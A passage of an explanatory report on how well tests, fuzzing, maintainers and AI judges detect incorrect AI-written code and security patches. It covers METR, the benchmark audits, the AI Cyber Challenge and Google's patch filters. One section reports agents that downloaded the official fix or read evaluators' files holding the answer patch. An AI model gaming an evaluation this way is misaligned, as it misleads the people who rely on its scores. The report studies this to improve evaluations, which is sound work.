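In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing test results with maintainers' judgements of the same patches (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The pull requests came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

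The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches were human-written. Their projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them this time. METR scored the models relative to this figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models' scores with maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment makes sense, since reviewers who reject a third of good human work will also reject some good AI work. But 47 patches are too few to set a reliable standard, and METR's error margins do not include the uncertainty in that standard.

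Some of this gap comes from patches rejected mainly for poor quality. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two make a patch incorrect. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures shifted from failing tests to poor code quality alone. The next gain, with Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models. The 24 points therefore measure how far tests fall short of a maintainer's standards, which include quality as well as correctness.

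METR lists several reasons for caution. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The old versions of the projects could not run continuous integration, so maintainers judged the patches without the usual automatic checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence. With only the leading model of each period included, the figure is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

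Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who also wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch that violates any essential condition scores zero, and the others receive points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on the full set. On the 50 hardest tasks, it scored 13.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent.

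These scores cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because tests, scripts and AI judges check the maintainers' conditions, no maintainer reads the patch, and Cognition chose the tasks for their difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, has the label "Not enough info". The conditions can also be very specific. In one task, Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It sent the first line of a long warning through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch failed an essential condition because a later change to the function could make the two routes behave differently.

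Merged patches can still need repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and compares them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of later needing a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. At the time of merging, pull requests that would need a fix looked nearly the same as the rest. Within a project, the clearest signal was the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in the pull request. Agents and people may take on different kinds of work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having an agent write the code.

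### Tests that reject correct patches

Making tests stricter to catch more wrong patches can also make them reject correct ones, which lowers *s* in the formula. If the strong agent's tests accepted half as many correct patches and *f* stayed the same, the chance that a passing patch is correct would fall from 79 to 66 percent. False rejections therefore discard correct fixes and also raise the share of wrong patches among those that pass.

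OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it reviewed. OpenAI staff picked these from the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. In 35.5 percent of the reviewed tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name failed before the test could start. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the task description. For example, a developer had fixed three faults in a SymPy function at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

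The 59.4 percent covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 if all the unaudited ones are sound. METR had found a much smaller problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That sample is small, and most of METR's models were weaker than those of 2026. Weak models fail mostly because their patches are wrong, but as models improve, faulty tests will account for a growing share of their failures.

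When a test requires something the task description leaves out, a model may pass partly because it read about the official fix during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added this parameter.

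OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

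Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may come from guessing or remembering what the tests check for.

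A filter that looks good at rejecting wrong patches can leave a project with fewer repairs. Wu and colleagues give an example from an evaluation of ten repair tools. Before filtering, the tools' first choice was correct for 176 combinations of tool and bug. A filter called PATCH-SIM reduced this to 127, while another, PRISM, raised it to 185. PATCH-SIM had kept all 29 correct patches in its original trial on generated patches, though it had also rejected 16 of 194 patches by human developers.

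### When people disagree about correctness

All these audits need someone to judge which patches are correct, and people often disagree. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgments for each. All five developers agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4 percent. The majority's view mostly matched the labels that earlier researchers had given, so a panel can settle many disputes by voting. But none of the developers maintained the programs, and a majority of outsiders may not know about a requirement that a maintainer never wrote down.

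Tests can also reveal mistakes in human review. Researchers had labelled 257 patches in a set of 638 as correct, and automatically generated tests flagged 16 of these. On closer inspection, the label was wrong in ten cases and the test in six.

METR's 68 percent figure is also relevant here, because even people who can merge a patch may reject one that their own project accepted years before. Standards change, and maintainers of the same project may disagree. On average, the maintainers in METR's study rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to being ready to merge, so many of their objections were probably about small fixes.

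### Five kinds of evidence to record

Wu and colleagues want evaluators to report the evidence behind a verdict of "correct". Their evidence profile has five parts, shown here with what an evaluator might honestly report for Patch A.

| Evidence | What to record | Patch A |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests and when, and what the agent saw of them or their results | The agent wrote the test for 10 items from the complaint and saw both tests' results while working |
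| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and existing behaviours the tests cover | Two list lengths, 10 and 12, at one page size |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether they share a source with the patch | The shop's requirement for 10 items; for 12, only the expectation of a positive number |
| Execution integrity | Which versions and tests ran, and any skips, errors or timeouts | Both tests ran to the end on the patched code |
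| Label adjudication | Who judged the patch against the requirements, on what grounds, and with what doubts | Nobody has checked that every item appears on a page |

The hidden tests in the first row stop being an independent check once an agent uses their results to revise its patch, even if it learns only whether the patch passed. In the last row, evaluators should keep undecided cases as a separate group, as Wang and colleagues did with their 51, because forcing them into "correct" or "wrong" changes the error rate.

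The profile does not produce a score, and a strong entry in one row cannot make up for a weak one in another. If every test passes, for instance, the shop still knows no more about 12 items. Wu and colleagues have not yet measured whether different assessors would fill in the profile the same way, or whether it saves reviewers any work.

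## Testing security patches

A test of `page_count` requires someone to specify how many pages the list should have. Many security flaws can be tested against a simpler rule, that no input should make a program crash or corrupt its own memory. Whoever finds such a flaw usually supplies a proof-of-concept input that triggers it, often crashing the program. An agent can rerun that input after every edit without knowing what the software is for. But a program that no longer crashes may still be open to the same attack, or may no longer work as intended.

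### Compile, replay, run the tests

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check, in which the agent compiles the patched program with a sanitizer, replays the proof-of-concept input and runs the project's existing tests. A sanitizer adds checks during compilation that report memory errors when the program runs. A C program can write past the end of the memory it reserved, damage other data and keep running. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, stops the program at the bad write and prints a stack trace. Without it, a replay might pass only because the damage landed somewhere harmless. But AddressSanitizer can't detect a flaw that lets one customer read another's orders, because such a flaw doesn't corrupt the program's memory.

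Suppose the online shop prints gift labels with a small C program. The program reserves 16 bytes for the recipient's name, then copies as many bytes as the request contains. The shop wants the program to print names of up to 16 bytes and refuse longer ones. An attacker sends 100 bytes, and the program writes 84 of them over whatever lies next in memory. Patch C reserves 128 bytes instead of 16. Patch D refuses any name longer than 16 bytes, and Patch E refuses any name longer than 8.

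| | 3 bytes (existing test) | 100 bytes (proof of concept) | 200 bytes | 12 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | prints | refuses | refuses | prints |
| Faulty code | prints | overflows | overflows | prints |
| Patch C | prints | prints | overflows | prints |
| Patch D | prints | refuses | refuses | prints |
| Patch E | prints | refuses | refuses | refuses |

All three patches pass the usual check, because the replay checks only for a memory error and the one existing test uses a short name. Only Patch D is correct. With Patch C, the attack still works if the attacker sends a longer name. Patch E is safe, but it rejects a customer called Christopher.

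### What fuzzing adds

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. To test a patch, it can repeatedly alter the proof-of-concept input to look for variants of the same attack. It would break Patch C as soon as it tried a name longer than 128 bytes.

Wang, Basque and colleagues tested how often patches that pass the usual check still fail against variants of the original flaw. They ran several repair tools on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs and used a fuzzer to search for variants of each flaw for 12 hours. Patches from OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, passed the usual check on 174 flaws, but variants still crashed the program on 21 of them (12 percent). The figures were 23 of 175 for Kumushi, the team's own agent, and 26 of 154 for an older system called PatchAgent.

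Fuzzing still misses many patches that don't fix the underlying defect. Eight graduate students with experience in security research reviewed the 305 patches from Codex and Kumushi that had survived fuzzing. Three students labelled each patch without knowing which tool had written it. By majority vote, they judged that 57 patches, 34 from Codex and 23 from Kumushi, prevented the crash without repairing the defect. The remaining defect isn't always exploitable, but it may be reachable by a route that the fuzzer didn't find in 12 hours.

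Fuzzing for crashes would not expose Patch E either, because refusing a name is not a crash. Meta (2025) therefore combines fuzzing with differential testing in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for security repairs. Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. If a project has no official fix to compare against, it can compare the patched program with the old one on inputs that never triggered the flaw. The old label printer handles a 12-byte name correctly, so this comparison would reveal Patch E's refusal.

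### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public trial of automatic security repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), each team's system worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects adapted from real open-source software, with $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in C and Java code. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that a language model could not have seen the fixes in training.

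A system could earn 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, 3 to 6 for a patch, and 0.5 to 1 for a verdict on whether a static analysis warning was real. It could also link its findings about the same flaw, gaining or losing up to 7 points depending on whether the links were right. The organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Points declined over time, so a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one.

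In the semifinal a year earlier, a system had to find its own triggering input before it could score with a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This works much like a search for variants, since a patch that blocks only one team's input is likely to fail on another's. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest.

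DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent, up from 25 percent in the semifinal. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Because the 43 patches are the combined result of seven systems, a maintainer can't use that figure to judge how often to trust one agent's patch.

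### Reading every patch that passed

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) comes closer to that. Members of the team, which had won the final, took 63 crashes from the contest and gave them to ten combinations of agent software and model, all current in February 2026. The agents received the code, the triggering input and the crash log, worked with their default settings, and had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, software compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the input, and any error went back to the agent. Reviewers then examined all 630 results by hand and had 456 of them cross-checked.

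The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71 percent), and about 20 percent of their patches that passed automatic checks were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, and about 40 percent of its passing patches were wrong. By these rounded figures, roughly 56 patches passed for the best and 60 for the weakest, so ranking them by automatic checks alone would have put them about equal or the weakest ahead. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had fixed 33 on the same task.

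The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5, while switching agent software with the same model usually changed the result by only a few patches. Team Atlanta ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches, for 34 of the flaws, that had passed every automatic check. They sorted these patches by cause, sometimes assigning one patch to several causes.

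| Cause | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value, followed by an early exit that skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer in place of a corrected off-by-one calculation |
| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge allocations |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | A length taken from a network packet, which the attacker controls |
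| Wrong security strategy | 15 | A list of permitted protocols for a lookup that the program should disable |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

Patch E belongs in the first row and Patch C in the second. The first row is the largest. Neither a replay nor a fuzzer that looks for crashes would find the errors in it. To catch them automatically, a project needs better tests of ordinary behaviour, which have little to do with security.

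Team Atlanta also tried choosing among several agents' patches. For each flaw, GPT-5.3 Codex, running in GitHub's Copilot agent, received between three and ten patches that had passed the checks and picked the one it considered most likely to be correct. On flaws where at least one passing patch was wrong, its choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches, except with seven or eight candidates, when it tied with the best agent. Three candidates gave the best result on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably helping. Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches helps because the larger buffer in Patch C, for example, looks like an evasion next to Patch D. The method can't help when every candidate is wrong, and the AI judge can make mistakes too.

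### Crash replay against the maintainers' tests

Reading 630 patches takes more work than most evaluators can do. Maintainers often add a test when they fix a flaw, and researchers can run that test on an agent's patch instead. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, did this for 112 historical bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They replayed each input that triggered a bug ten times, in case the crash was intermittent, then ran the old regression tests, followed by the maintainers' new ones.

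A bug in the programming language PHP shows why the new tests matter. PHP's `range` function produces a sequence of numbers or letters. The function checked whether both of its arguments were text by adding their internal type codes, but some mixed pairs gave the same total as two pieces of text. For those pairs, it treated a number as text and crashed. The maintainers changed the function to check each type separately. An AI-generated patch instead raised an error whenever one of the arguments was not text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and it fails with the AI-generated patch. The maintainers' new test includes this call.

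Le, Shi and Xing ran three Claude models in the same agent software, without showing them the triggering inputs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed old regression tests | Passed maintainers' new tests | Failed new tests, of those that stopped the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

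Stronger models did better on both measures, but even with Opus 4.7, a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The old regression tests barely distinguished the models. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, which covered three other repair systems and 209 flaws. More than 40 percent of the patches that passed the replay and the old tests failed the new ones.

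The maintainers' tests can be too narrow, like the benchmark tests that OpenAI audited, so some of these failures are probably sound patches that took a different approach. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) found five security tests that had rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points, much less than the gap of almost 30 points between the two measures for Opus 4.7. The tests can also be too lenient. When Yu, Shi and colleagues compared passing patches with the maintainers' fixes, they judged somewhat over 70 percent equivalent. The rest had problems such as needless complexity.

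### Instructions and leaked answers

Le, Shi and Xing also gave the agent, running Sonnet 4.0, the commands for building and testing each project. Of the 25 C and C++ bugs, the number on which it stopped the crash rose from 18 to 23 (72 to 92 percent), but the number on which its patch passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 7 to 9 (28 to 36 percent). The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build with the same standard commands. For a C project, build instructions may therefore help an agent stop crashes as much as a better model would, without making its patches much better.

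The form of the triggering input also affected the results. For the 62 Go bugs, the input was a short, readable program, and showing it to the agent raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4 to 95.2 percent. The share of bugs for which the maintainers' tests passed rose from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. For the C and C++ bugs, the input was usually an opaque file, and showing it changed neither figure.

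Some agents found an existing fix instead of working one out themselves. In one run, Claude Code had web access and downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. In another, the researchers had left the project's full change history in place, and the agent copied the pattern of an earlier fix almost line for line. A developer would search the history too, so the agent behaved sensibly and the test was badly designed. In a third case, the agent had permission to read the evaluators' files, which included the official patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly.

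The set-up also produced false failures. One agent fixed a flaw correctly and improved the project's tests, but its edits conflicted with the maintainers' version of the same test file, so the evaluation software recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32 percent of the cases in a full run. Le, Shi and Xing reviewed five benchmarks used with language-model agents and found some weakness of these kinds in each.

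### Six flaws that need larger repairs

The lowest success rate comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company sells password and access-management software, and its research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws whose full repair required changes in several files, functions or code paths. Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, under three configurations and nine prompts, some of which contained deliberately wrong information. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the existing fix.

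Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0 percent fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The other 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a clean-fix rate above 67 percent.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised particular characters in the input, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page puts the share of robust fixes at 17 percent when fragile patches are excluded.

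With correct guidance about the cause and the repair, 31 percent of patches were clean, compared with 15 percent with wrong guidance. In August, TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gave the success rate with correct guidance as 65 percent. 1Password's revised account does not explain the change. Wrong guidance did serious harm by either figure, but it is unclear how much correct guidance helped, because 31 percent is only five points above the average for all prompts, good and bad.

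The grading is also open to doubt. flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) cites the full research paper as reporting that the two tested models also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' review 65.9 percent of the time. According to the post, the graders treated the Linux maintainers' first fix as correct, although it contained an off-by-one error that the maintainers repaired in their next commit. The error reappeared in 248 of the 783 patches for that flaw, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. These misses would make the 26 percent figure too high for Linux, but graders this unreliable may also have failed sound patches elsewhere.

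1Password has an interest in a striking result, since the study brought attention to its new research unit. But it published all the patches and its testing software, so others can regrade the patches. The study has no comparable figure for human developers, and the Linux example suggests that their first attempts to fix such flaws are not always right either.

### Why the rates differ

Some of the studies' percentages are shares of all flaws or attempts, and others are shares of only the patches that passed a check. Press reports easily mix these up. The table separates them, and for Wang, Basque and colleagues it uses the results for Codex.

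| Study | Flaws | Judge | Correct, of all attempts | Wrong, of patches that stopped the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63 planted | Researchers reading every patch | 57–71% | 20–40% |
| Wang, Basque and colleagues | 178 historical | Fuzzing, then three reviewers | 67% | 32% |
| Le, Shi and Xing (Opus 4.7) | 112 historical | Maintainers' tests | 61% | 33% |
| 1Password | 6 recent and complex | Mostly AI graders, by flyingpenguin's account | 26% | not reported |

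The first three studies agree fairly well. For a typical memory error and a good agent from the first half of 2026, a maintainer might expect about one in three patches that survive crash replay to be wrong or superficial, and perhaps one in five with the best configuration. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies judged patches differently. Team Atlanta counted an unwanted change in behaviour as an error, whereas the reviewers for Wang, Basque and colleagues mainly asked whether the patch repaired the cause.

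1Password's models were newer than most of the others, so weaker models can't explain its low figure of 26 percent. Its tasks were harder, because the researchers deliberately chose flaws that need changes in several places. Some prompts also misled the models, so the average depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. 1Password also reports feedback, received after publication, that its constraints, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have held the agents back. Team Atlanta's agents, by contrast, received the results of failed checks and could try again. The 26 percent is better read as a warning about complicated flaws and misleading prompts than as the success rate of AI patching in general.

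### Releasing now or checking longer

An agent can write a security patch in less than an hour, but a thorough check takes longer, and the old code stays open to attack in the meantime. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system that submitted at the last minute lost half its points, while one whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only another 6 percent of its total for the task. These rules favored submitting early and checking little. Maintainers have to be stricter because users depend on their software, which was not the case in the contest.

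Le, Shi and Xing take the opposite position, calling a patch that blocks the triggering input but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. That claim is too strong when attackers are already using the input. Patch C would stop everyone who had only copied the 100-byte attack, and the shop could leave the report open while someone wrote Patch D. Patch C would be worse than no fix if the shop closed the report. In an open-source project, a published patch also shows attackers which lines to study, so an incomplete one can lead them to the remaining flaw.

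Some flaws are much more urgent to patch than others. According to Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*, the updates that Microsoft released on August 11, 2026 fixed at least 398 flaws. Attackers were already exploiting one of them, and details of two others were public. Most attackers could learn of the remaining flaws only from the release, so an extra day of testing beforehand would probably have added little risk. Any delay still carries some risk, because someone else may find the same flaw independently, and AI tools make that more likely.

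A rough calculation can help decide whether to delay a patch for a further check. Let *c* be the chance that the check shows the patch is bad, and *r* the harm from releasing a bad patch as a fraction of the harm from a successful attack. The check is worth the wait if the chance of a successful attack during the wait is below *c* × *r*. Twelve hours of fuzzing caught 12 percent of the Codex patches that had passed the usual check. If a bad patch does a tenth as much harm as an attack, fuzzing before release is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack in those 12 hours is below 1.2 percent. The chance would often be that low for a flaw that only its finder knows about, but not for the one that attackers were already using in August.

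Human review does better. Reviewers rejected 34 of the 153 Codex patches that survived fuzzing, or 22 percent, and Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes to review a patch. With the same assumed costs, review is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack within those 16 minutes exceeds 2.2 percent. This calculation leaves out the time a patch waits for a qualified reviewer, which may be far longer. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a statement quoted by 1Password, that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

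When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it is often best to have someone read the patch, release it as a stopgap if it blocks the known attack without breaking anything important, and run the fuzzer afterwards. If the fuzzer finds a variant, the maintainers need a second patch, but users have had some protection in the meantime.

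## AI judges that filter or rank patches

Someone who reviews every patch that passes its tests will spend much of that time on incorrect patches. An AI judge can read the patches first. It typically receives the bug report, the patch and the test logs. Some judges also receive a specification of what the fixed program should do, which a model has inferred from the report and the code. Depending on its instructions, the judge accepts or rejects the patch, writes comments for a person to act on, or ranks the patch against others, as in Team Atlanta's trial with security patches.

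### SpecRover's reviewer

*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) describes a repair system whose judge assesses the test as well as the patch. One agent uses the bug report to write a test that reproduces the bug. A second searches the code for the fault and writes a short summary of what each function it reads should do. A third uses these summaries to write a patch.

The system then runs the test on the old program and on the patched one. The reviewer agent receives the report, the test, the patch and both results, with a warning that the test and the patch may both be wrong. It returns a separate verdict on each, with an explanation. If it rejects either, the explanation goes back to the agent that wrote it, which tries again. An accepted patch must still pass the project's regression tests. If it fails, the system starts over, up to three times. If every candidate fails, a last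 agent rereads the report and picks one anyway, because a correct fix sometimes has to break an old test.

For example, a function in scikit-learn crashed because it tried to convert text to numbers in two places. The first patch caught the error in only one. The reviewer explained that the patched program still attempted a conversion later, and the next patch handled both.

Judging the test separately from the patch can prevent a correct patch from being rejected. Suppose the test for `page_count` wrongly requires 3 pages for 10 items, so Patch B fails it. A reviewer that compares the test with the customer's complaint can reject the test and keep the patch. The error in Patch A is harder to catch, because the patch passes a correct test for 10 items and a reviewer reading the logs would have no reason to try 12.

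Ruan and colleagues measured the reviewer on 119 tasks for which the system had written a reproduction test. It accepted 52 patches, 26 of them correct, and rejected 67, 16 of them correct. Review raised the share of correct patches from 35 percent to 50 percent but discarded 16 of the 42 correct ones.

The paper compares the 50 percent with 27 percent for Agentless, the next-best tool, but the Agentless figure covers all 300 benchmark tasks, including those for which SpecRover had no reproduction test. Only 15 points of the 23-point difference come from the reviewer. The comparison also counts a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. When Ruan and colleagues read the 93 SpecRover patches that passed, they found that only 56 were equivalent to the developers' fixes. SpecRover ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model would probably judge better.

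### Showing people fewer patches

In *Agentic AI for Software*, Roychoudhury (2026) recommends sending developers a patch only if the reviewer has accepted it. This is a form of abstention, in which a system declines doubtful cases. Its results can be measured by precision (the share of shown patches that are correct) and coverage (the share of all cases in which the system shows a patch).

Suppose an agent writes one patch for each of 100 faults, and 40 of the patches are correct. A judge scores each patch, and the pipeline shows only those above a cut-off.

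| Cut-off | Patches shown | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| Moderate | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| Strict | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

The strict cut-off has the best precision but discards 24 of the 40 correct patches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time a correct patch saves. If reading a patch takes 10 minutes and a correct one saves a developer 30 minutes, the moderate cut-off is best, with a net saving of 400 minutes, compared with 280 for the strict cut-off and 200 for showing every patch. If a correct patch saves an hour, showing every patch is best. These figures leave out the harm done when a reader approves a wrong patch. Including it would favour a stricter cut-off.

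### Google's two filters

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two filters on a repair agent at Google. Google's staff ran the study on the company's private code, so the results are self-reported, as are Meta's results for its own repair agent and judge.

The first filter uses a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read a bug's title and description before the agent starts and predict whether the agent will fix it. The prompt lists signs of a fixable bug, such as a clear problem, an exact location in the code and a fix that is likely to be small. If the model gives "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent doesn't attempt the bug.

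The second filter judges the finished patch. It first drops patches that fail to build or fail the regression tests, and those where the agent's own last test run failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a "fix specification" from the bug report and the original contents of the files that the patch changed. In a second call, the model is given the report, the patch, the test results and this specification, and it answers yes or no with an explanation. The system calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. It can then show every patch that got a yes, or only those with the highest scores.

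In the main trial, the agent tried to fix each of 174 human-reported bugs 20 times. A patch counted as correct if it passed a reproduction test that the agent had not seen. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it to estimate how many bugs would get a correct fix if developers saw one patch per bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is correct | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
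| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| First filter | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Both, every yes | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Both, top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Both, top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 |

The strictest setting raises the share of correct patches from one in nine to about one in two. But developers then see patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs, and the number of bugs that get a correct fix falls from about 20 to about 6. Most of this loss comes from the first filter. Adding the judge's yes-or-no verdict slightly increases the number of correct fixes, because it helps pick a better patch from the 20 attempts.

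The judge rejected many more of the wrong patches when it had the specification. Among patches that had passed the build and regression tests, 19 percent were correct. Without a specification, a version of the judge that read the agent's whole record accepted nearly every correct patch but rejected only 7 percent of the wrong ones. With the specification, it rejected 58 percent of the wrong patches and 24 percent of the correct ones, so 30 percent of the patches it accepted were correct.

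Higher cut-offs filter out many more correct patches. Cambronero and colleagues calculated the chance that a bug's single correct patch would reach a developer. Averaged over bugs, it was 54 percent with the yes-or-no verdict and 16 percent with the strictest cut-off.

The study used only the second filter on two smaller sets of machine-reported bugs. The first set had 198 crashes from a live deployment, in which a program tried to use an object that did not exist. The strictest cut-off raised the share of acceptable patches from 38 to 62 percent. The second set had 50 faults found by sanitizers, each with a test that reproduced it. Half the patches that passed this test were acceptable, and the strictest cut-off raised the share to 62 percent. But without any judge, a developer who looked at four patches that had passed the test had a 74 percent chance of seeing an acceptable one.

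### Reading at random instead

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) examined whether patch filters save work by comparing six of them with a developer who picks patches at random until one is correct. Two filters analysed the code, two ran it and two were trained on earlier patches. Random picking did better in 71 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the filter.

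AI judges often have few patches to filter. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment with ten repair tools in which, when a tool produced any patches for a bug, it produced a median of two different ones. Even with four patches, two of them correct, a developer who reads two at random misses both correct ones only one time in six. A filter that wrongly rejects a correct patch can easily add more reading than it saves. Still, a pipeline that shows only one patch per bug needs some way to choose it.

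Filters can also look better in their first trial than in later use. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of the correct ones. But it lowered the number of correct first choices in the later evaluation with ten repair tools. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, attribute such losses to filters that misclassify correct patches. They trained PRISM, the filter that did better in the ten-tool evaluation, to preserve correct patches. Wu and colleagues report that PRISM also reduced the number of patches a developer would have to read before reaching the first correct one by 12 percent, from 609 to 537 across the tools.

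### Review agents on real pull requests

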